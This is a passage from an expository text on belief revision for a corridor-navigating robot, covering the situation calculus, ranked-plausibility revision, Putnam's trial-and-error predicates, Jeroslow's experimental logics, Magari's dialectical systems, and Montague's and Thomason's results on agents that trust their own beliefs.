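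This also means the designer writes fewer axioms. With 50 fluents and 20 actions, a designer needs 50 axioms, but might otherwise need nearly 1,000 to specify which actions leave which facts unchanged. To find out whether the door is open after 1,000 actions, however, the robot may still have to apply the door's axiom 1,000 times, and then do the same for every other fluent. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls this the inferential frame problem. His fluent calculus addresses it with axioms that update the whole state, again in classical logic.

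### Belief as truth in the most plausible histories

Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, added beliefs that a robot can take back (the journal version appeared in 2011). The robot starts with a set of histories it considers possible, each with a plausibility rank, where 0 is the most plausible. Then three rules apply:

- After each action, the robot keeps a history only if its sensor would have given the same reading there as it actually gave.
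- A history's rank never changes.
- The robot believes whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked histories it has left.

Shapiro and colleagues assume accurate sensors, so for now let the robot's sensor read "open" exactly when the door is open. The door is in fact closed, and the robot considers two possibilities:

| At the start | Rank | After driving | Reading if the robot looks | After looking |
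|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0 | Kept | "Open" | Dropped |
| Door closed | 1 | Kept | "Closed" | Kept |

Let D be the theory made up of these axioms, and let Bel(A, s) mean that the robot believes A in situation s. D proves:

1. Bel(Open, S0)
2. Bel(Open, do(drive, S0))
3. Bel(¬Open, do(look, do(drive, S0)))

The robot gives up a belief between lines 2 and 3, but D loses no theorem. All three lines were provable before the robot moved.

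D includes the fact that the door is closed at the start. A robot that reasoned from D would have known this, so D can only be an outsider's description. The robot's own description would leave that fact out and add the reading as a premise when it arrived. Line 3 would then become provable only after the robot looked, and lines 1 and 2 would remain provable.

The same method handles longer sequences. In an example from Shapiro and colleagues, a robot thinks it is in room 1 with the light off. It is actually in room 2, and the lights in both rooms are on. It checks the light and concludes that the light in room 1 is on. Next it checks which room it is in, finds that it isn't in room 1, and no longer has a belief about whether the light in room 1 is on. Finally it goes to room 1, checks again and believes that the light is on. One fixed theory proves what the robot believes in each situation.

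The robot also knows what it believes now and what it used to believe. After looking at the door, it believes that the door was already closed and that it had been wrong to think otherwise. If it had closed the door itself, it would believe that its earlier belief had been right. The first change is a revision and the second is an update, and the robot itself can distinguish them.

D can prove that the robot's beliefs are consistent, as long as some history fits the readings. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Bel(A, s) is shorthand for the claim that A holds in certain histories, not a statement about the code number of A. The diagonal lemma therefore doesn't produce the sentence that Löb's proof needs. If D contains arithmetic, Löb's theorem still applies to provability in D itself.

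### When readings conflict

Suppose the sensor reads "closed" and then "open", although nobody has touched the door. No history fits both readings, so the robot considers no history possible and believes everything. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that no later action can repair this. Adding the two readings as premises also makes the designer's theory inconsistent, because it includes the axiom that the sensor is accurate.

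A designer can prevent this by including sensor errors in the histories. *Belief Change with Noisy Sensing in the Situation Calculus* (Ma et al., 2011) extended the method in this way and showed that the agent can still identify the actual situation if the proportion of bad readings is limited. Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque used weights instead of ranks. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous* (2018) describes their account, in which the degree of belief in a sentence is the weight of the possible worlds where it is true, divided by the total weight. In the corridor, the theory proves both of the familiar probabilities that the door is open, 0.9 for the situation before the "closed" reading and about 0.32 for the situation after it.

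Schwering, Lakemeyer and Pagnucco (2017), in *Belief revision and projection in the epistemic situation calculus*, treat a reading as a message that may be false. A message changes the plausibility ranking of histories without permanently eliminating any, so a later message can reverse its effect. The designer marks each kind of message as weak or strong. Weak messages trigger natural revision, which moves only the most plausible matching worlds to the front, and strong messages trigger lexicographic revision, which moves all matching worlds to the front.

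In their example, an agent believes that a box is empty, but also that if it isn't, it contains only an unbroken gift. She drops the box and hears a clink, which is a weak message that something inside has broken. She now believes that the gift is in the box and broken, though she has no idea what the gift is. Then she takes out an unbroken object and concludes that this is the gift and that it didn't break after all. If the clink had been a strong message, she would have kept believing that something in the box broke, and concluded that the box had contained at least two things.

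Shapiro and colleagues had also tried letting readings change the ranking, but abandoned this because it interfered with the robot's beliefs about its own beliefs. In one version, the robot believed that a light was off but also believed that, once it checked, it would believe the light was on. Schwering and colleagues avoid such problems by making a world's rank independent of which world is actual.

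### Working out what the robot will believe

The agent's belief about the gift is a conditional belief, written B(α ⇒ β), which holds if β is true in the most plausible worlds where α is true. Conditional beliefs make it possible to predict how a message will change the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot drives up the corridor and then hears that the door is closed. If it considers a closed door possible, it will believe it is going to be late if and only if it believed, just before the message, that it would be late if the door was closed. The successor state axioms let us eliminate the driving in the same way, leaving a question about the robot's initial beliefs. This method is called regression.

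The equivalence is the Ramsey test. Gärdenfors's proof that this test conflicts with the AGM postulates depends on the robot keeping its old conditionals whenever it learns something compatible with its beliefs. Here, each message changes the ranking and therefore the conditionals, so the proof does not apply.

The other method, progression, applies each action to the stored beliefs and then discards the past. Regression is simpler, but it has to work back through the whole history for every question, which is impractical after a million actions. Progression updates the beliefs only once per action, but each update can take a lot of computation, and the result may not be expressible in first-order logic. Schwering and colleagues suggest that a robot could use regression for short-term planning and apply progression to the accumulated actions when it is idle. Neither method makes the problem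 decidable in general, because their language includes first-order logic.

### An implementation that uses defaults

Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues wrote in *Implementing Belief Change in the Situation Calculus and an Application* (2013) that there was still no working implementation of belief in the situation calculus. They wanted one for a task based on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. In the task, someone sends a robot to fetch the red cup from the kitchen table, which holds only a blue cup and a red plate.

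In the situation calculus version, the robot considers every way of matching the names in its instructions to real objects. With three objects and one name there are three ways, but with the same three objects and ten names there are 59,049. Pagnucco and colleagues judged this infeasible to implement directly, so they translated the problem into default logic. The robot assumes by default that the object is on the table, that it is a cup and that it is red, in that order of priority. When it sees the table, it can't keep all three assumptions, so it drops the one about colour and picks up the blue cup.

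They sketch a proof that the two versions always give the same beliefs about the world, though the default version can't express beliefs about beliefs. They don't report a trial on a physical robot. Jin and Thielscher worked in the related fluent calculus. In *Representing Beliefs in the Fluent Calculus*, they added belief change to FLUX, a language for programming agents, and proved that the program matches their axioms.

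The monotonic theory specified what the robot should believe, and a non-monotonic program was the practical way to compute those beliefs. It is therefore hard to argue that the task requires either kind of logic.

### The argument from dated facts

The situation calculus suggests a more general argument, which applies to any robot controlled by a program:

1. The program computes an output from the readings it has received so far.
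2. PA can represent every computable function. So if the program outputs A after a particular list of readings, PA proves that it does.
3. A new reading makes a longer list. A theorem about the longer list doesn't contradict a theorem about the shorter one.
4. PA can therefore describe everything the program ever adopts or takes back, without losing a theorem.

This is correct and covers any truth maintenance system or belief base that runs on a computer. It doesn't cover every ideal in the theory of default reasoning, because some default theories have consequences that no program, and no robot anyone could build, can compute.

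An obvious reply is that describing a revision is different from carrying one out. PA may prove that the robot outputs "closed" at step 2, but the theorem describes the robot only because the robot contains a program that switches from "open" to "closed". Without that program, the robot in the corridor would not revise its belief.

A defender of the argument can answer that the core could do this itself, as the function EU(o, a) does for the agent that acts only on proofs. Such a robot proves which route is best given its dated readings. It never adopts the plain belief that the door is closed, so it has nothing to retract.

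The robot still needs to know which list of readings is current. "The readings up to 9:55 favour the corridor" remains a theorem at ten o'clock, but the robot must stop acting on it. It must also drop a sentence like "it is now 9:55" when the minute is over. Replacing "now" with a date would make the sentence permanent but remove the information the robot needs. A clock and a rule to use the latest list are enough for this. These parts of the robot change, but they do not amount to a non-monotonic logic.

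### Causes missing from the list

The dated facts in the general argument are about the program, so they stay true whatever happens to the door, provided the hardware works. Dated facts about the door also depend on the successor state axiom, which may be wrong.

Suppose the robot has its accurate sensor and sees that the door is open. It drives closer, and a draught blows the door shut. The robot looks again and reads "closed". The axiom lists only one action that closes the door, and the robot knows that all it did was drive, so D proves that the door is still open. The new reading implies that the door is closed, so D is now inconsistent and proves every sentence, though it hasn't lost a theorem.

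The "only if" in the axiom replaced the default that things stay as they are. To write it, the designer had to assume that the list of causes was complete. That assumption is also a default, but the designer adopted it before the robot was switched on, and the robot cannot withdraw it. Shapiro and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this with a telephone call that may wake a sleeping cat. Their axiom for whether the cat is awake has a gap labelled "other actions that can wake cats". Anyone who used the axiom would have to list those actions, and would probably forget some.

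The designer could add a catch-all action, "something else closes the door", but in the framework of Shapiro and colleagues the robot still couldn't consider that this action had occurred unnoticed, because all the histories it considers possible contain the same actions since the start. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) removes this restriction by having the agent rank the actions that may have occurred as well as the states of the world. The robot can then explain the closed door by an event it missed, but it can no longer prove that the door stays open while it drives. It only believes this, because the histories without a draught rank as more plausible, and it may have to retract the belief. The robot also has many more histories to consider. If each of 20 facts might change unnoticed at each of ten steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations.

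In the system of Schwering and colleagues, no message can make the agent give up its axioms about actions, because it knows them, meaning that they hold in every world at every rank. *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2020) describes agents that can change their beliefs about what actions do, by preferring the histories with the fewest abnormalities. One of these agents fails to pick up some objects and decides that they must have been slippery.

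This helps only if objects can be slippery in at least one of the histories. Shapiro and colleagues point out that most frameworks share this limit, because an agent avoids inconsistency only if it starts with enough alternatives. A designer can add draughts, slippery objects and faulty hinges, and each addition lets the theory stay consistent after another kind of unexpected event. When something happens that fits none of the histories, someone has to change the axioms. A robot alone in the building has to change them itself, and its theory gives it no procedure for doing so.

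## A theory that learns by trial and error

A robot whose axioms leave out draughts may have to revise them itself. It could adopt axioms provisionally and drop the ones that lead to contradictions. Logicians have studied such procedures since the 1960s and found questions that no procedure can answer correctly in every case without sometimes retracting an answer.

### Procedures that may change their answers

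An ordinary decision procedure gives one answer and stops. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a machine may change its answer. The machine receives a number and prints a sequence of yeses and nos. It may switch between them a finite number of times, and each switch is called a mind change. Its last answer must be correct, but it doesn't have to indicate which answer is the last. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the journal, under the name "limiting recursion".

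Formally, a set P of numbers is decidable in the limit if there is a computable function g(x, t), with values 0 and 1, such that for every x:

- if x is in P, then g(x, t) = 1 from some t onwards;
- if x is not in P, then g(x, t) = 0 from some t onwards.

Putnam called membership in such a set a trial and error predicate.

Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, gives the example of testing whether a theory is consistent. The procedure starts with the answer "consistent", generates the theory's proofs one after another, and switches to "inconsistent" if it finds a contradiction. It changes its answer at most once, and an answer of "inconsistent" is certain. If the theory is consistent, the answer is right from the start, but watching the procedure never confirms it.

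Putnam described such sets as decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and is eventually right, but is never sure that the latest answer is correct.

### Why a procedure may have to take back a "yes"

Suppose a procedure g decides P in the limit and never takes back a "yes". Then P is recursively enumerable, meaning that a program can list its members:

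1. If x is in P, the answer is eventually "yes", so g(x, t) = 1 for some t.
2. If g(x, t) = 1 for some t, the procedure never takes that answer back, so x is in P.
3. A program can therefore list P by computing g(x, t) for every pair of numbers and adding x to the list whenever the value is 1.

No program can list the consistent theories. Consider theories of the form PA + "program e never halts". If e halts, PA proves that it does, so the theory is inconsistent. If e never halts, the theory is consistent because all its axioms are true. A program that listed the consistent theories could thus list the programs that never halt. Running every program in parallel lists the ones that halt. Each program would eventually appear on one list or the other, which would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can do that. So any procedure that is eventually right about every theory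 must sometimes take back the answer "consistent".

A program can even force the retraction. By a counterpart of the diagonal lemma, a program e can use its own code to run the procedure on the theory PA + "e never halts", and halt as soon as the procedure answers "consistent". If the procedure never gives that answer, e never halts, so the theory is consistent and the procedure has failed. If the procedure does give that answer, e halts, so the theory is inconsistent and the procedure has to retract.

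A procedure can avoid all this by giving no answer until it has a proof, but then it never answers for some consistent theories. A robot that has to decide whether to use a theory can't stay neutral in this way, because using the theory until a contradiction turns up amounts to answering "consistent".

As with any program, PA can describe these changes of answer without losing a theorem, so they don't require a non-monotonic logic.

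### What trial and error can decide

Putnam proved that the sets decidable in the limit are exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets. A set is Δ⁰₂ if "x is in the set" can be written both as "for some a, for every b, R(x, a, b)" and as "for every a, for some b, S(x, a, b)", where a computer can check R and S.

One half of the proof is short. The final answer is "yes" if and only if there is a time after which every answer is "yes", which has the "for some, for every" form. Since the answers always settle, this is equivalent to there being a later "yes" after every time, which has the "for every, for some" form.

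For the other half, note that non-membership in a Δ⁰₂ set also has the form "for some a, for every b". Each value of a is then a candidate witness for "yes" and a candidate witness for "no". The procedure puts all the candidates in one list, alternating between the two sides, and tests them against more and more values of b. At each step it gives the answer backed by the first candidate it has not yet refuted. Some candidate is correct, and the procedure eventually refutes every incorrect one listed before it. From then on, the answer stays the same. (Putnam's own construction is slightly different.)

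Putnam showed that the number of mind changes has a fixed maximum exactly when P can be built from recursively enumerable sets with "and", "or" and "not". Some Δ⁰₂ questions have no such maximum. An example is whether an even number of the programs in a list halt, where the list can be any length. For a list of n programs, a procedure can start with "even" and switch each time another program halts, so n mind changes are enough. No procedure can guarantee fewer, because the programs can be written so that another one halts whenever the procedure's current answer is right.

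### A sensor that may fail again

Suppose the robot tests its sensor every morning against a door whose position it knows. After a repair, it has to predict whether the sensor will ever fail again. It can answer "no" and switch to "yes" if a test fails. As with consistency, it changes its answer at most once, and it can't be sure of a "no", since the sensor could pass any number of tests and still fail the next morning.

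This argument depends only on the assumption that another failure is always possible, not on the halting problem. Under that assumption, a robot that is eventually right in every case must be prepared to retract a "no".

Other parts of the mathematics don't carry over so well. Putnam's machine has unlimited time, but the robot will eventually be scrapped, and after that it can't fail again. A number also stays in or out of P forever, whereas a technician can replace the sensor. Being right in the limit is a weak guarantee too, because a procedure can give absurd answers for a billion mornings and still satisfy Putnam's definition if it then settles on the right one. A probability is more useful for planning tomorrow's deliveries. If the robot initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then after 100 successful tests it estimates a 1 in 102 chance that the next test will fail.

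The robot cannot reliably answer some questions, even if it can change its answer any number of times. Suppose it asks whether a sensor's failures will ever stop, and the sensor fails each morning if and only if the robot's latest answer was "they will stop".

- If the robot settles on "they will stop", the sensor fails every morning from then on.
- If it settles on "they won't stop", the sensor never fails again.
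- If it never settles, it has no final answer.

So no method of answering is right in the limit for every possible sensor. Real sensors don't respond to the robot's beliefs, but the example shows that a robot can't have a guarantee that covers every sequence of failures.

### Experimental logics

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, applied trial and error to whole theories. An experimental logic is a computable relation H(t, x, y), which means that at time t the system accepts y as a justification for the sentence x. A justification may be a proof, but the system may reject it later. Jeroslow distinguished two ways for a sentence to last:

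- A sentence is recurring if the system accepts it at infinitely many times.
- A sentence is stable if, from some time on, the system always accepts the same justification for it.

The theorems are the recurring sentences. The logic is convergent if every theorem is stable. If a system accepted "the door is open" at every even step and dropped it at every odd step, that sentence would be recurring but not stable, so the system would not be convergent.

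The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets. Some of these cannot be the set of theorems of an ordinary formal theory, because a program can list an ordinary theory's theorems, but no program can list these sets. One might hope that a self-correcting theory could avoid Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Jeroslow showed that a trial-and-error theory H cannot prove every true universal sentence if it is consistent and convergent, proves everything PA proves, and is closed under first-order reasoning. A universal sentence states that every number has a particular property that a computer can check. An example is "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA."

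We can slightly rearrange a proof by Godziszewski. Let Rec(A) and Stbl(A) be the arithmetical sentences stating that A is recurring and that A is stable.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D such that H proves D ↔ ¬Rec(D). In effect, D states that H eventually stops accepting D for good.
2. Suppose D is a theorem of H. Since H is convergent, D is stable, so Stbl(D) is true. If H proved Stbl(D), it would also prove Rec(D) and therefore ¬D, which would make it inconsistent. So H does not prove Stbl(D).
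3. Suppose instead that D is not a theorem. Then D is not recurring, so ¬Rec(D) is true. If H proved ¬Rec(D), it would also prove D. So H does not prove ¬Rec(D).
4. In both cases, H fails to prove a true sentence of the form "there is a time t after which a certain condition always holds" (for Stbl(D), the sentence also says that there is a justification y).
5. Choose values that make this sentence true. The claim that the condition always holds after that particular t is a true universal sentence. If H proved it, H would also prove the sentence in line 4. So H does not prove it.

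The missing sentence states when H's verdict on D becomes final. If D is a theorem, the sentence gives a time from which H always accepts a particular justification for D. If D is not a theorem, it gives a time after which H never accepts D again. H's verdict is final by then, but H can't prove that it is, just as an observer of Putnam's machine can't tell which answer is the last.

This differs from Löb's theorem because Rec violates necessitation. If D is a theorem, H also proves ¬Rec(D), which is false. A finite calculation can check a proof in PA, but none can confirm in general that a system will accept a sentence forever. A consistent system that proves its own consistency must also violate one of the derivability conditions, but avoiding Löb's theorem this way doesn't make a theory complete and true.

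It follows that no convergent procedure has exactly the theorems of PA plus all true universal sentences. This is surprising because a procedure can handle each universal sentence alone by answering "true" until a counterexample turns up. The difficulty comes from the sentences' consequences. Suppose a program prints a test result every morning, and its failures eventually stop. Then for some t, "there are no failures after t" is a true universal sentence, so the theory proves that the failures stop. If they don't stop, the theory doesn't prove that they do, because its axioms are true. A convergent procedure for the theorems would therefore settle on the right answer about whether the failures stop for every such program. But it would settle on the wrong answer for a program that fails on exactly those mornings when the procedure's current answer is that the program's failures stop.

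### Stronger kinds of trial and error

*Experimental Logics and Π⁰₃ Theories* (Hájek, 1977) simplified the definition by leaving out the justifications, and generalised Jeroslow's result. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) restates the generalisation that if a consistent theory contains PA and its theorems form a Δ⁰ₙ set, it does not contain every true Π⁰ₙ₋₁ sentence. The subscript counts alternating blocks of "for every" and "for some", and a Π sentence starts with "for every". Jeroslow's theorem is the case n = 2. A robot that could somehow look up the final answers of trial-and-error procedures could have a more complicated set of theorems, but it would still miss truths one level further up.

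The theorem allows H to decide every sentence. Some Δ⁰₂ theories contain PA, are consistent and decide every sentence. By Jeroslow's result, such a theory lacks some true universal sentence, so it must contain that sentence's negation, which is false. Salehi and Seraji show that, for theories whose axioms no program can list, consistency alone does not imply incompleteness. They also repair a small gap in one of Hájek's proofs, which assumes a stronger form of consistency.

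T. G. McCarthy's *Self-reference and Incompleteness in a Non-monotonic Setting* (1994) builds on work by Putnam and Jeroslow to study analogues of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for non-monotonic reasoning.

### Dialectical systems

Experimental logics don't specify why a system accepts or drops a sentence. Roberto Magari proposed a more definite procedure in the 1970s, called a dialectical system, as a model of how a mathematician or a mathematical community develops a theory. It has a fixed list of candidate axioms and a monotonic consequence relation whose consequences it discovers gradually. At each step:

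1. If the system has found no contradiction among the axioms it currently accepts, it adds the next one on the list.
2. If it has found a contradiction, it takes the shortest initial part of its list that produces one and drops the last axiom in that part. It then reconsiders everything further down the list.

Suppose the building's software keeps a door shut until a certain program halts. The robot knows this and considers three axioms in order: "the program never halts", "the door will open one day" and "the lift works". It adopts the first two, notices that they conflict, drops the one about the door, and then adopts the one about the lift. Much later, it traces the program's run far enough to see it halt, so it drops the first axiom. It goes back down the list, and this time it can keep both the door and lift axioms.

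The robot can drop the first axiom at most once. It can drop the second at most twice, once with the first in place and once without it, and the third at most four times. This limit doubles with each place on the list but is always finite, so every axiom is eventually either kept or dropped for good. The final set of axioms is Δ⁰₂.

No program can carry out AGM revision with PA built into the consequence relation, but *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) shows how a dialectical system can approach such a revision in the limit. The candidate axioms are the old beliefs, in order of importance, and the new belief is always available as a premise.

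The system can also accept a whole computable sequence of outside truths. If the robot's observations could enter this way, the sensor reading after the draught would eventually make the system drop the axiom that only the close-door action closes doors. But the system never drops an outside truth, so the robot should enter only sensor reports, not claims about the door.

Dropping an axiom can discard useful information. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (Amidei, Pianigiani and colleagues, 2016) therefore lets a system replace an axiom when it meets a counterexample. In an example from Andrews and San Mauro, the number 2 refutes "all prime numbers are odd", so the system replaces this axiom with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". The robot could likewise replace its axiom about doors with one that mentions draughts. However, the designer has to supply the function that chooses replacements,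 and if that function keeps producing bad ones for the same place on the list, the system may never settle.

Andrews and San Mauro prove that systems able to both drop and replace axioms can reach some final belief sets that no replacement-only system can. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and error mathematics*, had already shown that systems with replacement can reach every final set that the original kind can, and more. Andrews and San Mauro conclude that intelligent belief management needs both operations. Their theorem gives only limited support for this, because it compares the belief sets the systems can reach, not how many of those beliefs are true.

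Consistency is a weak test of truth. Suppose the list contains every sentence of arithmetic and the consequence relation includes PA. The final theory then decides every sentence, because the system drops a sentence only if the earlier axioms it keeps imply the negation. By Jeroslow's theorem, the theory also contains a false sentence. If "PA is inconsistent" is first on the list and PA is consistent, the robot will keep that sentence forever, because PA can't refute it. A different order could give a different complete theory.

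### Which revision policies reach the truth

*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2014) applies the same standard of success to agents that rank possible worlds by plausibility. The agent receives an endless stream of observations and believes whatever holds in its most plausible worlds. It succeeds if, whichever world is actual, it eventually singles out that world and never changes its mind again. Baltag and colleagues call a revision policy universal if, given a suitable initial ranking, it can learn everything that any method can learn.

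Conditioning deletes every world that contradicts the observation. Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds that fit the observation to the front of the plausibility ranking, while minimal (or natural) revision moves only the most plausible of them. If the observations include all the observable truths and no errors, conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but minimal revision is not. Universality may require a ranking with an endless series of ever more plausible worlds and no most plausible one.

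*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) repeats a three-world example in which minimal revision fails. In robot terms, suppose the robot's card opens the east door only, the west door only, or both. The robot can observe a door opening for its card but can never observe that a door will always stay shut. It has to rank "both" as the least plausible. Otherwise, it could keep believing "both" when the card opens only one door, because no observation would rule "both" out.

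Now suppose the card opens both doors, and the robot sees the east door open and then the west door:

| Policy | After the east door opens | After the west door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | East only | Both |
| Lexicographic | East only | Both |
| Minimal | East only | West only |

With minimal revision, "west only" is still more plausible than "both" when the west door opens, so the robot moves "west only" to the front and in effect forgets about the east door. If the doors keep opening in turn, the robot keeps changing its mind forever.

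Baccini and colleagues also show that minimal revision succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of observations that are all true together only in that world, provided the robot starts with every world equally plausible. For example, if the card reader showed a red light whenever the card didn't work, two observations would identify the right world.

Errors change the comparison. Conditioning fails after a single false reading if that reading makes it delete the actual world. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if there are finitely many errors and a later observation corrects each one. Minimal revision can fail under the same conditions. Suppose the door is open and the lift is broken. The robot starts with no opinion about either and gets these readings:

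1. "The lift works", which is false.
2. "The door is closed", which is false.
3. "The door is open", which is true.
4. "The lift is broken", which is true and repeats forever.

At step 4, minimal revision brings forward the two worlds that were tied as most plausible among those with a broken lift. The door is open in one and closed in the other, because steps 2 and 3 rearranged only worlds with a working lift. The robot never again has a belief about whether the door is open. With lexicographic revision, it would correctly believe that the door is open.

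All these guarantees require the actual world to be among those the robot considers. The guarantee for lexicographic revision also requires the errors to end, but the corridor sensor makes them for as long as it runs. Even if the door stays closed, a robot that takes each reading as a claim about the door will keep changing its mind. If the errors are independent, it can instead count the readings and believe the majority. With probability 1, it will then change its mind only finitely often and end up with the right answer.

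## An agent that believes some of its beliefs are wrong

A robot that has taken back hundreds of beliefs has good evidence that some of its current ones are false. Suppose it plans 100 deliveries and concludes by default that the corridor door will be open for each one. Each conclusion has a 90% chance of being true. If the occasions are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 1 in 38,000, so the robot should believe that at least one is false. But adding this belief can make its beliefs inconsistent. Believing instead that all its beliefs are true can cause even worse problems.

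### Oracles, jumps and fixes

Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986), divides default reasoning into three parts, which he calls oracles, jumps and fixes. In the corridor they work like this:

- The oracle establishes that nothing the robot believes implies that the door will be closed. Perlis chose the word because no program can settle such questions in general.
- The jump takes the robot from the tentative conclusion that the door will be open to the plain belief that it will be.
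- The fix comes after a conflict. The robot suppresses the plain belief and records that this occasion was abnormal.

The oracle makes the reasoning non-monotonic, the jump makes it unsound, and the fix restores consistency. Reiter's default logic and McCarthy's circumscription have no fixes. In both, a reasoner given a new premise starts again from the larger set and keeps no record of its earlier conclusions. Perlis thinks a commonsense reasoner should be able to remember its mistakes and expect to make more.

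Nutter would avoid the jump and keep the conclusion marked as tentative. Perlis replies that belief depends on use, and he defines an agent as believing a sentence if it is willing to use that sentence as a step in working out what to do. Someone who relies on his car being where he parked it believes that it is there, even if he admits that it may have been moved. If he also checks the buses in case the car is missing, he believes only that the car is probably there. By this definition, a robot that plans its route through the door believes that the door will be open.

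### A list with a mistake in it

Perlis developed his argument from Israel's view that a rational agent will believe that some of its beliefs are false. Israel suggested that the agent's beliefs are therefore inconsistent, but Perlis shows that this does not follow. Suppose the robot believes "the door is open", "the lift works" and "some belief of mine is false". To derive a contradiction, it would also have to believe that these three are its only beliefs, which would itself be a fourth belief.

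The contradiction does follow if the robot has a suitable list. Perlis defines two kinds of reasoner:

- A recollective reasoner can list every conclusion it has ever drawn by default. For each one, it either still holds the conclusion and believes that it does, or has withdrawn it and believes that it has.
- A Socratic reasoner believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false. It also accepts, for every sentence A, that if "A" is false, then not A.

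A reasoner whose beliefs are closed under ordinary logic cannot be recollective, Socratic and consistent all at once. Suppose the robot has withdrawn 4 of its 100 predictions about the door.

1. It can list the 96 predictions it still holds, because it is recollective.
2. It believes that at least one of them is false, because it is Socratic.
3. So it believes that the 96 predictions are not all true.
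4. It also believes each of the 96, so by ordinary logic it believes that they are all true.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The argument needs no self-referential sentence. Withdrawing a few more predictions hardly helps, because the robot would have to withdraw 90 of the 96 before the rest were more likely than not to all be true.

The probabilities are consistent, since each prediction can be 90% likely while their conjunction is almost certainly false. The contradiction arises when the agent goes from judging each prediction likely to accepting it as true. Philosophers know similar cases as the lottery paradox and the preface paradox. In the preface paradox, an author stands by every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes.

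One response is to stop combining beliefs. Perlis imagines a zookeeper who has a written record of 1,000 birds he has judged able to fly. The zookeeper won't leave any of their cages open, because he believes of each bird that it can fly. But he worries when the vet is late, because he also believes that some of the birds are ill and can't fly. He refuses to conclude that all of them can. Perlis finds this sensible, but points out that the zookeeper's beliefs still contradict one another, even if he never derives the contradiction. The standard default systems can't reason this way, because every logical consequence of their conclusions is also a conclusion.

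### Admitting that there are exceptions

Perlis also considers what happens if a default reasoner has only a plain axiom that exceptions exist. Suppose the robot uses default logic and is certain that the door will be closed on at least one of the 100 deliveries. Each extension then contains 99 deliveries with an open door and one with a closed door. If the robot picks one extension, it expects a closed door on one arbitrarily chosen delivery. If it accepts only what is in every extension, it has no belief about any particular delivery, but it concludes that the door will be closed exactly once. The probability of exactly one closed door is about 1 in 3,400, since the expected number is ten.

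Circumscription loses its conclusions even without a list. Suppose the robot assumes that the door is closed in working hours as rarely as its axioms allow. This normally lets it conclude that the door is open at ten. If the designer adds the true axiom "the door is closed at some time in working hours", the door is closed at ten in one of the minimal models, so the robot can no longer draw that conclusion. Naming the exceptional time c doesn't help unless the robot also assumes that c is not ten o'clock, which is what it needed to find out.

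McDermott and Doyle's logic expresses a default as an axiom, such as "if a bird can consistently be assumed to fly, it flies". An agent that also believes this rule sometimes fails contradicts the axiom, so its beliefs are inconsistent. Moore's logic has the same problem because its defaults are also ordinary sentences. Default logic avoids the contradiction because its defaults are rules of inference, which the agent follows without believing them as sentences.

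### An agent that trusts all its beliefs

Suppose the robot instead believes that it makes no mistakes. Let BA be the sentence, built from the code number of A, that the robot accepts A. Assume that what the robot accepts includes basic arithmetic and is closed under ordinary logic. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that it can't consistently have both of these properties:

- Self-trust: it accepts BA → A for every sentence A, which is the soundness schema.
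- Necessitation: whenever it accepts A, it accepts BA.

The proof is short, and Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a version of it. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence N that amounts to "I do not accept this sentence". The robot accepts each of the following lines:

1. N ↔ ¬BN, by the diagonal lemma.
2. BN → N, by self-trust.
3. BN → ¬BN, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬BN, from line 3.
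5. N, from lines 1 and 4.
6. BN, by necessitation from line 5.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

Löb's theorem also requires distribution and positive introspection, but this proof uses neither. It doesn't use monotonicity either, because every line concerns the same set of accepted sentences. If that set has both properties that the proof assumes, it is inconsistent, whether it is an extension of a default theory or the result of a hundred revisions.

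PA plus the soundness schema for PA avoids inconsistency because it lacks necessitation for PA's provability operator. For example, it proves that PA is consistent, but not that PA proves its own consistency.

### Believing that one's beliefs are true

Richmond Thomason published a version for belief in 1980. In this version, the robot has to believe that its beliefs are true, but they don't have to be. Perlis lists the conditions: the robot believes arithmetic and all logical truths, its beliefs satisfy distribution and positive introspection, and it believes BA → A for every A. A robot that meets these conditions believes every sentence.

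To see why, let A be "the building is on fire", and let L be a sentence equivalent to BL → A, as in the proof of Löb's theorem. The robot believes each of these:

1. L ↔ (BL → A), because it believes arithmetic.
2. BL → L, by self-trust.
3. BL → A, from lines 1 and 2.
4. L, from lines 1 and 3.
5. BL, by positive introspection.
6. A, from lines 3 and 5.

Lines 3 to 6 are the last four lines of Löb's proof, carried out inside the robot's beliefs. Löb assumed trust only in A and needed several steps to reach line 3, but this robot also trusts its belief in L, so it reaches line 3 immediately.

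A robot that trusts its own beliefs makes a mistake even without positive introspection, which is used only at line 5 of Montague's proof. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, proves Thomason's theorem with the sentence N. The robot believes BN → N and N ↔ ¬BN, so it believes ¬BN, as in lines 1 to 4 of Montague's proof. It therefore also believes N, which makes its belief that ¬BN false. So if a robot believes arithmetic, reasons logically and believes that all its beliefs are true, at least one of its beliefs is false.

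### Self-reference by accident

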